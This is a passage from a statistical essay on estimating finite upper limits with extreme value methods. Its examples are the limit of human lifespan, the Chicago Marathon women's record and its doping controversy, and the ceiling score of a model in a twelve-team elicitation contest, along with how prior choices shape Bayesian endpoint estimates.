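The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of gaps. Each gap is the score ranked k + 1 minus one of the scores ranked k + 1 to 2k. No gap is negative, so the estimate never falls below the best score. The table shows the calculation for the twelve scores with k = 5.

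| Rank | Score | Gap below 70 | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 |
| 7 | 68 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 65 | 5 | 0.193 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 61 | 9 | 0.170 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 58 | 12 | 0.152 | 1.82 |

The last column adds up to 4.8, which puts the endpoint at 82.8. The calculation does not use the scores of 76, 75, 73 and 72, so they could lie anywhere between 70 and 78 without changing the estimate.

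This follows from the derivation. When ξ = 0, halving the share of draws above a high level raises that level by a step that changes only slowly from one halving to the next. The remaining steps add up to the distance from that level to the endpoint. In a sample, the steps add up to the distance from the starting score to the best score, because the scores in between cancel. Fraga Alves and Neves take a weighted average of this distance over starting ranks k + 1 to 2k and add it to the score ranked k + 1. For k = 5, the weighted mean of the scores ranked 6 to 10 is 65.2, which is 12.8 points below the best score of 78. Adding 12.8 to the sixth-ranked score of 70 gives an endpoint estimate of 82.8.

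The formula thus measures a distance from one set of ranks and applies it at a higher set. If ξ = 0, this causes little error because all of these ranks are nearly the same distance from the endpoint. If ξ is negative, the lower ranks are noticeably further from the endpoint.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose the scores follow a GPD with negative ξ down to rank 2k, and let τ be the distance from the score ranked k + 1 to the endpoint. In large samples, measuring from lower ranks makes the estimate too high by

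τ × [(2^|ξ| − 1)/(|ξ| log 2) − 1],

which is 7 percent of τ if ξ = −0.2 and 20 percent if ξ = −0.5. On the other side, the formula uses the best score as if it were the endpoint. The best score falls short by about τ × Γ(1 + |ξ|)/k^|ξ| on average, where Γ is the gamma function. The table gives the net error as a share of τ.

| ξ | k = 5 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 78% too low | 48% too low |
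| −0.2 | 60% too low | 19% too low |
| −0.5 | 23% too low | 16% too high |
| −1 | 12% too high | 44% too high |

If the true endpoint for the teams were 95 and ξ were −0.2, the estimate with k = 5 would average about 80, so an estimate of 82.8 is not evidence against an endpoint of 95. The estimator does not require an estimate of ξ, but the size and direction of its error depend on ξ.

Fraga Alves and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true endpoint as k grows and k/n shrinks, because τ then goes to zero. They also find that the form of the random error changes at ξ = −1/2. The error from the best score shrinks like 1/k^|ξ|, and the error from the average gap shrinks like 1/√k. When ξ is between −1/2 and 0, the best score's error shrinks more slowly and dominates, so the limit is a lopsided Weibull distribution. When ξ is below −1/2, the average gap's error dominates and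 the limit is normal. At exactly −1/2, both errors matter. Maximum likelihood, in contrast, has normal errors only when ξ is above −1/2.

Fraga Alves and colleagues also offer versions that subtract the expected errors. These versions need estimates of ξ and the scale, which the original formula was meant to avoid, and their results vary more from sample to sample.

### How it did in simulations

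Fraga Alves and colleagues compared the estimator with the sample maximum, maximum likelihood, and a variant of the moment estimator that uses plain excesses instead of their logarithms. They drew 300 samples of 1,000 observations from each of four families of distributions, with ξ at −0.5 and −0.2. The table gives the average absolute error for three of the families. Models 1 and 2 have an upper endpoint of 0 and no lower limit, while Model 3 runs from 0 to 1.

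| Model | ξ | Sample maximum | General estimator | Moment type | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.231 | 0.041 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.173 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.095 |

The general estimator does better in five of the six rows, in some by a wide margin. But each figure uses the k that gave its estimator the smallest average error, and an analyst with real data cannot know which k that is.

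The choice of k matters greatly in the second row. For Model 1 with ξ = −0.2, the largest of 1,000 observations falls about 0.23 short of the endpoint on average. The average gap makes up almost exactly this amount when k is about 475, which uses about 950 of the 1,000 observations. The lower half of the sample extends far enough down to cancel the shortfall at the top. The small error therefore comes from two large errors that offset each other, and is weak evidence of how well the formula captures the tail. Model 3 has no values below 0, so the cancellation is incomplete and maximum likelihood does better.

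In the simulations, the general estimator was more stable than the two rivals that estimate ξ. Its estimates varied little throughout. The rivals' estimates swung widely when they used fewer than about 100 top observations, and for ξ = −0.2 the swings sometimes continued up to 300. The general estimator's low variance is useful, but it comes with a bias that the analyst cannot see.

### The oldest women on record

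Fraga Alves and colleagues then used the lifetimes of 1,272 women who died between 1986 and 2012 aged 110 or over. The data come from the Gerontology Research Group, whose list Belzile and colleagues reject for statistical use. The longest-lived woman was Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days.

Before estimating an endpoint, they tested whether there was one to estimate. The Greenwood test divides the mean square of the excesses by their squared mean. This ratio is about 2 for an exponential tail, which has ξ = 0, and smaller for a short one. A test of their own compares the distance from the threshold to the estimated endpoint with the distance between ranks k + 1 and 2k + 1. If

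G = (estimated endpoint − X_(k+1)) / (X_(k+1) − X_(2k+1)),

then log 2 × G − log k − (log 2)/2 approximately follows a Gumbel distribution when ξ = 0. A value below −1.10 rejects ξ = 0 in favour of a negative ξ at the 5 percent level.

The Greenwood test first rejected ξ = 0 at k = 465, and a separate test for a finite endpoint first gave a positive result at k = 487. Fraga Alves and colleagues' own test did not reject ξ = 0, and neither did a test based on the ratio of the largest excess to the mean. They chose k = 487. Because they scanned through values of k until the tests indicated a finite endpoint, their chance of finding one by accident was higher than 5 percent.

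With k = 487, the estimators give quite different limits.

| Method | Estimated endpoint (years) |
|---|---|
| General estimator | 122.9 |
| Moment type | 128.3 |
| General estimator, corrected for bias | 131.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 135.6 |

The general estimate is only half a year above Calment's age and depends almost entirely on her. In another database, the International Database on Longevity (IDL), she outlived everyone else by 3.18 years, and without her the estimate would fall by about three years. The bias correction adds almost nine years, so an analyst who accepts the fitted ξ of −0.087 should also accept that the uncorrected estimate is far too low.

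Fraga Alves and colleagues report a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 133.2 years, which is below the maximum-likelihood estimate of the endpoint from the same women's data. Calculating the bound also requires a value for ξ. If we use the maximum-likelihood estimates of ξ (−0.059) and the scale in their formula, the bound rises to about 140 years.

The likelihood estimates change with the threshold. The estimated endpoint is 135 years for a threshold of 110, 131 for 111, 142 for 112 and 191 for 113. Above 114, where 82 women remain, the fitted ξ is positive, so the fitted distribution has no endpoint.

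### Other estimators for short tails

Peter Hall proposed a likelihood method in 1982. He assumed that the chance of exceeding x falls like C(x^F − x)^α near the endpoint x^F. He then fitted x^F to the top k observations, with α either known or estimated alongside it. Since ξ = −1/α, the version with known α amounts to the earlier GPD fits with a fixed shape. If α is unknown, the likelihood again has an infinite spike at the best score.

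Another approach uses averages of high powers of the data, which the largest values dominate. Girard, Guillou and Stupfler (2012), in *Estimating an endpoint with high-order moments*, let the power grow with the sample size. The idea is easiest to see when the chance of exceeding x is exactly (1 − x/x^F)^α. If μ_p is the mean of X^p, then

(p + 1) μ_p/μ_(p+1) = (p + 1 + α)/x^F.

Calculating this for two powers p and q and subtracting cancels α and leaves (q − p)/x^F, so this method doesn't need ξ either. For the twelve scores, it gives an endpoint of 77.5 with powers of 10 and 20, which is below the best score, and 78.3 with powers of 20 and 40. The analyst has to choose the power, just as other methods require choosing k. *Estimating an endpoint with high order moments in the Weibull domain* (2012), by the same three researchers, extends the approach to all short-tailed distributions by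 transforming the data first.

A bootstrap draws many new samples from the data with replacement and repeats the estimate on each. Fraga Alves and Neves report that Li and Peng (2012) built a bootstrap endpoint estimator on Hall's method for ξ between −1/2 and 0. A simple bootstrap is awkward for endpoints because no resample can contain a value above the observed maximum. If we resample the twelve scores, the best score is again 78 in 65 percent of resamples and lower in the rest. The resamples therefore give no information about how far above 78 another set of teams might score.

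### Does human life have a limit?

The strongest case for a limit came from John Einmahl, Jesson Einmahl and Laurens de Haan (2019), who analysed the deaths of about 285,000 Dutch residents aged 92 or over between 1986 and 2015. They fitted a GPD to the oldest deaths of each year and found a negative ξ for both sexes in all 30 years. The estimated endpoint for women averaged 115.7 years, and the highest was 123.7. The estimates showed no upward trend, although many more people were reaching very old ages.

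Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, had reached the opposite conclusion from 566 validated lives of 110 years or more in the IDL. They found that the risk of death does not rise with age after 110, so the remaining lifetime is exponential and has no endpoint. Its mean is 1.34 years, and about 47 percent of people survive each further year. They still forecast that the longest life to end between 2018 and 2042 would be between 119 and 128 years. Kane Tanaka of Japan died in 2022 at 119, so the record for that period is already within the range.

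These results describe different ages, so they need not conflict. In the Dutch study, the threshold for women was between 95 and 99 years. In *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020), Belzile, Davison and colleagues fitted a GPD to validated Italian and partly validated French records at a series of higher thresholds. The table shows some of their estimates of ξ, with standard errors in brackets.

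| Threshold age | Italy: lives | Italy: ξ | France: lives | France: ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3,836 | −0.05 (0.02) | 9,835 | −0.06 (0.01) |
| 108 | 415 | −0.01 (0.06) | 1,210 | −0.02 (0.03) |
| 110 | 88 | 0.12 (0.17) | 240 | 0.05 (0.07) |

At 105 the data favour a finite limit. From 108 an exponential tail fits well, and the evidence for a limit disappears.

A rising death rate can produce a false limit on lifespan. Under a GPD, the death rate t years above the threshold age is 1/(σ + ξt), which becomes infinite at the endpoint if ξ is negative. Under the Gompertz law, which demographers have long used for adult mortality, the death rate grows by a constant percentage each year but never becomes infinite, so there is no endpoint. But a GPD fitted to Gompertz lifetimes above a given age has a ξ of about −b/h, where h is the death rate at that age and b is its yearly growth rate. If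 the death rate is 0.5 at age 100 and grows by 6 percent a year, then ξ is about −0.12 and σ is about 2, which puts the fitted endpoint at 100 + 2/0.12, or about 117 years.

That figure is close to a recent estimate by Robben and Kleinow (2026). In *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, they used registers of everyone aged 90 or over in Belgium and the Netherlands between 1995 and 2022. They set the threshold at age 100, which left 22,170 Belgians and 26,945 Dutch people. They estimated ξ at −0.134 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, with both 95 percent intervals well below zero. The scale depends on sex, household and other characteristics, so each group has its own limit. The median limit is about 117 years in Belgium and 118 in the Netherlands.

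Robben and Kleinow regard this as robust evidence of a finite limit. They tried thresholds from 98 to 102, and ξ stayed negative but drifted upwards. These thresholds are all below the ages at which Belzile and colleagues found that the evidence for a limit weakened. The narrow intervals are not enough to establish a limit, because they measure only sampling error and assume that the GPD is correct. Most of the more than 20,000 people above the threshold died soon after 100, so the fit mainly reflects how mortality rises at those ages.

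In their 2021 review, Belzile and colleagues tested this assumption on the records from the 2019 Dutch study. They let ξ differ between age bands and found that a single GPD fits above 104 but not above 98 or 101. They concluded that extrapolation from ages below 105 is unreliable, and suggested that the theory may apply only from about 109.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people enter the data. The number of people reaching 95 or 100 has grown for decades, so the deaths in any one year include too few of the oldest people relative to the younger old. Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan grouped people by year of death and did not correct for this. Such a correction can change the result greatly. Rootzén and Zholud estimated a limit of 116.0 years when they ignored how the Japanese records were collected, and found no limit when they allowed for it. But Robben and Kleinow made such a correction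 and still found a limit, so the choice of threshold must account for much of the remaining difference.

So few people reach 108 that the data may fail to rule out an exponential tail even if lifespan has a limit. Belzile and colleagues checked this by simulating lifetimes with a known limit. With the Italian, French and international records combined, their test would detect a limit at 125 years 96 percent of the time, one at 130 years 80 percent and one at 135 years 64 percent. A limit below about 130 is therefore unlikely if their model holds, but the test could easily miss one at 140.

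The 2021 review found similar results. Belzile and colleagues combined all their datasets and estimated a limit of about 135 years with a threshold of 105 (95 percent interval 131 to 143) and about 147 with a threshold of 108. With a threshold of 110, the estimate was above 180, if finite at all. These estimates are weak evidence that no limit exists, but fairly good evidence against a limit near 117 that applies to everyone.

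Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, offer a reason why careful studies keep disagreeing. They modelled mortality in twelve countries for people born between the mid-19th century and 1910. In their model, each person's risk of death keeps rising with age, but the frailest die first, so the average risk among survivors levels off. The age at which this plateau begins rose by about a quarter of a year with each birth year and is beyond 108 for the most recent cohorts. A threshold of age 105 can therefore fall on the plateau for people born in one decade and before it for people born later.

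Patricio and Missov do not estimate a maximum lifespan. Above about age 108, their data for most countries include fewer than ten deaths per age and birth year. They also accept that differences in age validation and choice of model explain some of the dispute.

The two sides differ little in practice. *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (Milholland, Dong and Vijg, 2018) argues that lives much beyond 120 are so improbable that it hardly matters whether the probability is exactly zero. If a 110-year-old has an even chance of surviving each year, the chance of reaching 130 is about one in a million. An analyst can estimate such a probability reasonably well without knowing whether the distribution has a finite endpoint.

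### Choosing k for twelve teams

Demographers can at least raise the threshold and see how the estimate changes. The general estimator uses 2k scores, so with twelve scores k cannot exceed 6. For k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the estimated endpoints are 78.8, 79.1, 80.8, 82.8 and 86.4.

The estimate climbs because a larger k averages gaps over more scores, including lower ones. It would climb even if the scores were evenly spaced, but it climbs faster here because the lower scores are further apart. The top five scores are one or two points apart, while the bottom five are three to seven points apart. With k = 6, the scores of 52 and 45 account for more than half of the 8.4 points that the formula adds to the best score.

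If the worst team had scored 25 instead of 45, the estimated ceiling for k = 6 would rise from 86.4 to 88.9, even though the lower score gives no information about what the model can do at its best.

Like Einmahl and Magnus, Fraga Alves and colleagues looked for a flat stretch in the estimates, and they found one for the supercentenarian women after roughly the first hundred observations. The twelve scores give only five usable estimates. These are flattest between k = 2 and k = 3, where the estimate rests on one or two gaps of one to three points, no larger than the sampling noise in a single score. A flat stretch would also show only that the estimate is stable, not that it is accurate. The women's estimate was flat near 123 years, nine years below the corrected value.

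The square-root rule instead gives k = 3, and choosing the first k at which the test based on G rejects ξ = 0 gives k = 4. At k = 5 that test rejects again, with a p-value of about 0.01, while the Greenwood test gives 0.18. They disagree because the Greenwood test uses only the scores from 70 up, while the test based on G also uses those down to 52. All of these p-values come from large-sample formulas that were not designed for five exceedances.

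In theory the best k depends on ξ and on how quickly the tail approaches a GPD, and twelve scores cannot supply either.

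## Fastest women's times at the Chicago Marathon: a GEV model with a trend

The lifespan and sprint estimates treat the limit as fixed, but marathon runners have improved so quickly that their limit seems to change over time. An analyst with results from many years can include that change in the model. Richard Smith, who worked out how maximum likelihood behaves when ξ is negative, did this with Abigail Mabe to judge a disputed world record.

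On 13 October 2024, Ruth Chepngetich won the Chicago Marathon in 2:09:56 and became the first woman to run under 2:10. She broke the world record by almost two minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya smashes world record by nearly 2 minutes* (2024), and finished more than seven and a half minutes ahead of the runner-up. Some commentators suspected doping. In *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, Mabe and Smith (2025) asked whether earlier results in Chicago made such a time implausible.

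### One race, one block

The classical way to fit a GEV distribution is the method of block maxima, which divides the data into comparable blocks and fits the distribution to only the best result from each. Here each year's race is a block. The races from 1998 to 2023 give 25 blocks, because the 2020 race was cancelled due to the pandemic.

The best time is the smallest, so the GEV formula needs a change of sign. Define

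Λ(y) = [1 + ξ(μ − y)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

In the limit, Λ(y) is the average number of runners who finish faster than y, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody beats y is then exp{−Λ(y)}, so the winning time is y or faster with probability

G(y) = 1 − exp{−Λ(y)}.

This is the GEV distribution for minima. Since Λ(μ) = 1, the location μ is the time that, on average, one runner per race beats. If ξ is negative, Λ falls to zero at the endpoint y = μ + σ/ξ, the fastest possible time.

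Keeping only the winner discards most of what a race shows about the leading runners. Smith helped to develop an extension in the 1980s that uses the r best results in each block. If the r fastest times in a race are z_1 ≤ … ≤ z_r, their joint density is

exp{−Λ(z_r)} × ∏ (1/σ)[1 + ξ(μ − z_k)/σ]^(−1/ξ − 1), with k running from 1 to r.

The product is the density of runners at each of the r times, and the exponential is the chance that nobody else finished ahead of z_r. When r = 1, the expression is the ordinary GEV density. Multiplying the full expression across all the races gives the likelihood.

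Mabe and Smith mainly used the ten fastest times from each race (r = 10), which gave them 250 times instead of 25. The nine runners behind each winner show how quickly the field thins out towards the front, which determines ξ. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the standard errors are about a third of those from the winners alone. A much larger r would include times too slow for the limit theorem to apply.

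Ten runners in one race share the same weather. In 2007 it was so hot that the police suspended the race after many runners collapsed, and times were slow throughout the field. The model has no term for a bad year, so it treats those ten slow times as independent. The reported standard errors are therefore probably too small.

### Three models for the trend

Mabe and Smith kept σ and ξ the same in every year and compared three assumptions about the location μ: that it was constant, that it changed by the same amount each year, or that it followed a linear trend whose slope changed after 2016, the year before Nike's carbon-plated Vaporfly shoes went on sale. A lower negative log-likelihood means a better fit.

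| Model for μ | ξ (standard error) | Negative log-likelihood | Estimated endpoint for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.511 (0.037) | 393.7 | 2:13:09 |
| Linear trend | −0.578 (0.041) | 384.1 | 2:12:33 |
| Change of slope after 2016 | −0.617 (0.047) | 376.1 | 2:07:15 |

Each model adds one parameter to the model above it. If the extra parameter were useless, twice the drop in the negative log-likelihood would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. The doubled drops are 19.2 and 16.0, so both parameters improve the fit by far more than chance would explain.

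In the linear model, μ falls by 0.21 minutes, or about 13 seconds, per race. In the third model, it hardly changes until 2016 and then falls by 1.62 minutes per race. The slope before 2016 appears with inconsistent signs, but only +0.11 reproduces the stated endpoint. A change of slope after 2010 fits slightly better than one after 2016, with a negative log-likelihood of 374.4, so the shoes probably don't explain all of the improvement. Mabe and Smith also mention larger financial rewards for records, better training and more races in which women can run behind fast men.

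Because σ and ξ are constant, the endpoint moves at the same rate as μ. In the third model, the limit therefore falls by 1.62 minutes every year. By 2029 the women's limit would be 1:59:08, faster than Sabastian Sawe's men's record, so the trend cannot continue for long.

*Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* models a moving endpoint differently. It fits the times beyond a threshold in six road-running events, with a common ξ of −0.25, and lets the scale of the excesses change with the year. In this model, the shoes make fast times more frequent but don't move the endpoint, which changes only with the scale. The model's assumptions therefore partly determine whether a new technique appears to raise the limit or just to help more people get near it.

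Later winning times in Chicago fell between the two trends. At the fitted values, the median winning time for 2026 would be about 2:16 with the linear trend and about 2:08 with the change of slope. World Athletics' *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races* (2026) reports that Hawi Feysa won in 2:13:33, after winning in 2:14:57 the year before. After three years, the median from the change-of-slope model, which had fitted the past best, was more than five minutes too fast.

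### Standard errors when ξ is below −1/2

All three estimates of ξ are below −1/2, where the standard theory of maximum likelihood no longer holds. The estimate from the best-fitting model is −0.617, and the range within two standard errors of it, −0.71 to −0.52, is entirely below −1/2.

Software usually computes a standard error from how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, and it will print one for any ξ. Its justification relies on the Fisher information, the average curvature over all samples the model could produce. When ξ is below −1/2, results very close to the endpoint produce such extreme curvature that this average is infinite. The printed standard error of 0.047 may still roughly indicate the uncertainty in ξ, but it doesn't support the usual normal interval, least of all for the endpoint.

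In this region, a few exceptional results have most of the influence on the endpoint. In the change-of-slope model, the fitted endpoint for 2019 is 2:13:44, 20 seconds faster than the 2:14:04 that Brigid Kosgei ran in Chicago that year. Any parameter values that put the 2019 endpoint slower than Kosgei's time have a likelihood of zero, so her run alone can constrain the whole trend line.

### The endpoint and the winning time

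Mabe and Smith then used a Bayesian analysis, which describes the uncertainty about the endpoint without assuming a normal or symmetric distribution. They examined the 2024 endpoint to assess whether a time under 2:10 was possible, and the 2024 winning time to assess whether such a time was likely in that race.

They used flat priors for log σ, ξ and the trend parameters. A prior that concentrated ξ near −0.5 hardly changed the results. They drew 5,000 sets of parameters from the posterior, and for each set they computed the endpoint and simulated 1,000 winning times.

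| Posterior probability for 2024 | Linear trend | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint under 2:10 | 3.4% | 98% |
| Winning time under 2:10 | 1.1% | 25% |

With the linear trend, plausible endpoints range from about 2:08 to 2:14. With a trend that changes slope, they extend almost down to the men's record at the time, and Mabe and Smith concede that few people in running would believe an endpoint that low.

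They repeated the analysis with other starting years, other dates for the change of slope and values of r from 5 to 20. The probability of a winning time under 2:10 ranged from 0.4 to 6.3 percent with the linear trend, and from about 3 to 39 percent with the change of slope.

The table's 1.1 percent probability of a winning time under 2:10 looks too high. Such a time is possible only if the endpoint is under 2:10, which has a probability of 3.4 percent. For both figures to be right, about a third of winners would have to run under 2:10 when the endpoint allows it, but a short tail has few results so close to its end. With an endpoint of 2:09, a ξ of −0.5 and the fitted μ of about 2:17:51, only about 1 percent of winners would do so. That would make the overall probability closer to 1 in 2,000 than 1 in 100.

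A reversed sign in the simulation could explain the discrepancy. Drawing the winning time from the GEV for maxima, whose longer tail points towards fast times, gives a probability of 0.8 percent at the fitted values, close to the reported figure. The change-of-slope probability would then be too low, since the formula for minima gives 36 percent at the same values. The record would be ordinary under the change of slope but very surprising under the other trend, so the case for its plausibility would depend on the slope having changed.

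### The verdict and the doping case

Mabe and Smith concluded in January 2025 that the probabilities were not small enough to cast serious doubt on the record, and that the performance alone gave no evidence of drug use. Smith had reached the opposite conclusion about Wang Junxia of China, who took more than 16 seconds off the 3,000 metres record in 1993. He estimated that, if someone broke that record, the probability of a time as good as Wang's was 0.00047. The corresponding probability for Chepngetich was 0.35, though it comes from the simulation with the apparent sign error.

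Six weeks later, on 14 March 2025, Chepngetich gave a urine sample that tested positive for hydrochlorothiazide, a banned diuretic that can hide other drugs. The estimated concentration was 3,800 nanograms per millilitre, 190 times the reporting limit, according to *Howman* (2025), a press release from the Athletics Integrity Unit, which handles doping cases in the sport. She admitted the violations and received a three-year ban in October 2025. Her earlier results stand, but the unit said it would keep investigating suspicious material from her phone.

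Price (2026) reports in *2hr 9min 56sec marathon record still stands* that the record was still official in October 2026. Chepngetich had passed a test at the race itself. Brett Clothier, head of the Integrity Unit, called the situation "not satisfactory, to be frank".

The ban doesn't prove that Chepngetich doped in Chicago, and it doesn't refute the statistical analysis, which addressed a narrower question. Smith (2025) explained in *The Marathon world record of Ruth Chepngetich* that a very small probability could be circumstantial evidence of drug use. A larger probability is not evidence of innocence, however. Comparing the two explanations also requires knowing how likely a runner who dopes is to run such a time, which the Chicago results don't show.

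The comparison data may not be clean either. Chepngetich had won in Chicago twice before 2024, so her earlier times helped determine the trend used to assess her 2024 time. If she or other leading runners were already doping, the fitted model describes a mixture of clean and doped performances.

In August 2026, Mabe and Smith repeated in *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?* that there was no reason to dispute the record. They added a modified conclusion that another woman would very probably break 2:10 in the near future. Two months later, Feysa's 2:13:33 was still fast enough for fourth place on the all-time list.

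### One result from a different population

Mabe and Smith sensibly left the 2024 race out of the fit. If they had included it in the constant model, any endpoint slower than that year's winning time of 2:09:56 would have had zero likelihood, however well it fit the other results. That one time would have lowered the estimated limit by more than three minutes. With μ and σ unchanged, ξ would have had to rise from −0.51 to at least −0.35, a change of more than four times its reported standard error.

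One invalid result can distort estimates from a small sample even more. Suppose a thirteenth team joins the twelve, trains the model on a leaked answer key and scores 95 percent. The excesses over the threshold of 70 are now 25, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2. The GPD likelihood still has an infinite spike where the endpoint equals the best score, now 95, but it also gains a rounded peak with ξ at about −0.07 and the endpoint at about 195. This peak is so flat that a tail with no endpoint has a likelihood 99 percent as high. The general estimator of Fraga Alves and Neves, with k = 5, rises from 82.8 to 99.1.

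An outlier therefore sets a minimum for the endpoint. Its distance from the other scores also makes the tail look longer, which can push the endpoint far beyond the outlier.

Leaving out every surprising score would be no better. If a team reached 95 with a legitimate new method, the model can do it, and discarding that score would make the estimate too low. We can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone, just as no one could tell from Chepngetich's time whether she had taken a banned substance. Someone has to inspect the team's method, ideally under rules written before the results come in.

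### Benchmark rounds as blocks

To copy the Chicago design, an analyst would treat each round of an elicitation contest as a block and use the scores of its top r teams. The trend would estimate how fast elicitation methods improve from one round to the next, so the analyst would at least not have to assume that the methods stay the same.

Getting enough rounds is the difficulty. A standard error of 0.05 when ξ is −0.2 requires about 256 top scores, which would take 26 rounds with the ten best teams from each, or 51 with the five best. Chicago's ten best were a tiny fraction of tens of thousands of finishers, but the ten best of twelve teams include scores of 61 and 58, so even five is a lot to count as extreme.

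Estimating a trend is even harder, because adding teams to a round reveals little about how rounds differ. The steep slope that produced the 2:07:15 estimate depends on only six races, those in the fit that took place after 2016. The standard error for the change of slope is 0.45 minutes per race, which adds up to about three minutes by 2024. The same problem would arise in an AI contest whenever a new technique changed the pace of improvement, since only later rounds would show the new slope.

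Very few suitable series exist. The contest Patel describes has thousands of teams but supplies only one block. A monthly contest on a fixed model and benchmark would take more than two years to reach 26 rounds, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. The teams would also have seen the questions many times, so part of any upward trend would come from familiarity with the test.

Using successive model releases as the blocks would produce data faster, but the trend would then combine the effects of better models and better elicitation. To infer anything about one model's limit, the analyst would have to assume that σ and ξ are the same for all models. A steady upward trend in percentages would also eventually push the endpoint above 100%. If the endpoint starts at 85 and rises by 5 points per round, it passes 100 in the fourth round after the first. A trend in logits avoids this,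 but it rules out a fixed, finite limit on the logit scale.

The twelve scores form a single block, so they contain no information about a trend. A GEV cannot be fitted to their maximum alone, because setting μ to 78 and shrinking σ towards zero makes the likelihood arbitrarily large. Using the r best scores instead reduces to the earlier GPD fit. Maximising over the remaining parameter gives the likelihood of a GPD with its threshold at the r-th best score, which itself counts as an excess of zero. For r = 6 the threshold is 70, and the likelihood again rises without limit as the endpoint approaches 78.

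## How much the prior decides: the twelve scores refitted

Five exceedances are too few to determine the shape parameter ξ, because the likelihood is nearly flat away from the spike at 78. A Bayesian analyst can add information through a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters set before seeing the data, as Mabe and Smith did for the marathon. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior. The posterior always yields an estimate, even when the scores contribute little, so we need to check how much of that estimate comes from them.

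### Priors from formal rules

Northrop and Attalides examine three priors for analysts who have no outside information. For the GPD, all three have the form π(ξ)/σ, so they differ only in how they weight the shape ξ. The factor 1/σ gives a scale σ between 1 and 2 the same weight as one between 10 and 20.

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. Its attraction is that analysts who write the same model with different parameters end up with the same prior. For the GPD it is

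π(σ, ξ) ∝ 1/[σ(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ)], for ξ > −1/2.

The prior stops at ξ = −1/2 because the Fisher information is infinite below that. Its density grows without limit as ξ falls toward −1/2, and more than a quarter of its weight on ξ lies between −0.5 and −0.4.

Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow*, consider the Jeffreys prior's restriction to shapes above −1/2 mild, since most models of interest have a shape between −1/2 and 1/2. Fuquene (2013), in *A Semiparametric Bayesian Extreme Value Model Using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, cites the view that shapes below −0.5 are very unusual in practice. But the fits to the Chicago Marathon ranged from −0.51 to −0.62, and the five excesses also suggest a shape below −0.5. The Jeffreys prior may therefore exclude the true shape when the data have a hard limit.

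The maximal data information (MDI) prior maximises the average information that the data add to the prior. For the GPD it is

π(σ, ξ) ∝ e^(−ξ)/σ.

This prior favours short tails, and its weight keeps growing as ξ falls towards minus infinity. The flat prior, which Pickands proposed in 1994, is 1/σ and weights every ξ equally. Its weakness is that flatness depends on the choice of parameters, and a prior that is flat in ξ is far from flat in the endpoint.

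### Valid posteriors and informative ones

These priors are all improper, meaning that none of them has a finite total. An improper prior gives a valid posterior only if its product with the likelihood has a finite total. The table gives the number of observations that guarantees this, according to Northrop and Attalides.

| Prior | GPD | GEV |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1 | Never valid |
| MDI, unmodified | Never valid | Never valid |
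| MDI with ξ ≥ −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat | 3 | 4 |

The unmodified MDI prior gives an invalid posterior however much data there is, because the prior grows exponentially as ξ falls while the likelihood shrinks only like a power of |ξ|. Cutting the prior off at any lower limit solves the problem, and Northrop and Attalides suggest −1, where the GPD becomes uniform. They also warn that an invalid posterior may go unnoticed, because the usual simulation software can still produce reasonable-looking output.

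However, a posterior can be valid even when the data provide no information about the shape ξ. Suppose the prior is π(ξ)/σ, where π(ξ) is a proper distribution, and there is a single excess z. Northrop and Attalides show that the posterior is valid. In their proof, averaging the likelihood over σ gives 1/z for every ξ, so the posterior for ξ is exactly its prior.

Five excesses constrain the endpoint only slightly better than one does. Under the flat prior, the twelve scores give a posterior median endpoint of 79.4. About 45 percent of the probability lies within one point of the best score, including 9 percent within a hundredth of a point, where the spike appears again. Another 16 percent belongs to tails with no endpoint, and 5 percent to finite endpoints above 100. The 90 percent interval runs from 78.00 to infinity.

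Ruling out shapes below −1 removes the spike, but 34 percent of the posterior then has no endpoint and 10 percent has one above 100, both of which are impossible for a percentage score.

*An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) notes that a likelihood-based interval for the endpoint may also extend to infinity when the estimated ξ is close to zero, so the problem is not limited to Bayesian methods.

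### Priors that pull the shape towards zero

Other priors deliberately add information. A penalized complexity prior treats ξ = 0, the exponential tail, as the simplest model and makes other shapes less probable the more their distributions differ from it. Opitz and colleagues derived one for the GPD in 2018, but only for ξ between 0 and 1. *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023) measures that difference another way, which pulls ξ less strongly towards zero. It also considers shapes from 0 to 1, so neither prior covers tails with an endpoint.

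Moins and colleagues extended the penalized complexity prior to negative shapes:

π(ξ) = (λ/2) · (1 − ξ/2)/(1 − ξ)^(3/2) · exp(−λ|ξ|/√(1 − ξ)), for ξ < 1.

The analyst chooses λ. The central 95 percent of the prior on the shape runs from −9.88 to 0.90 when λ = 1, which hardly restricts short tails, and from −0.34 to 0.25 when λ = 10. For any λ, half the prior probability is on positive shapes, for which the distribution has no upper endpoint.

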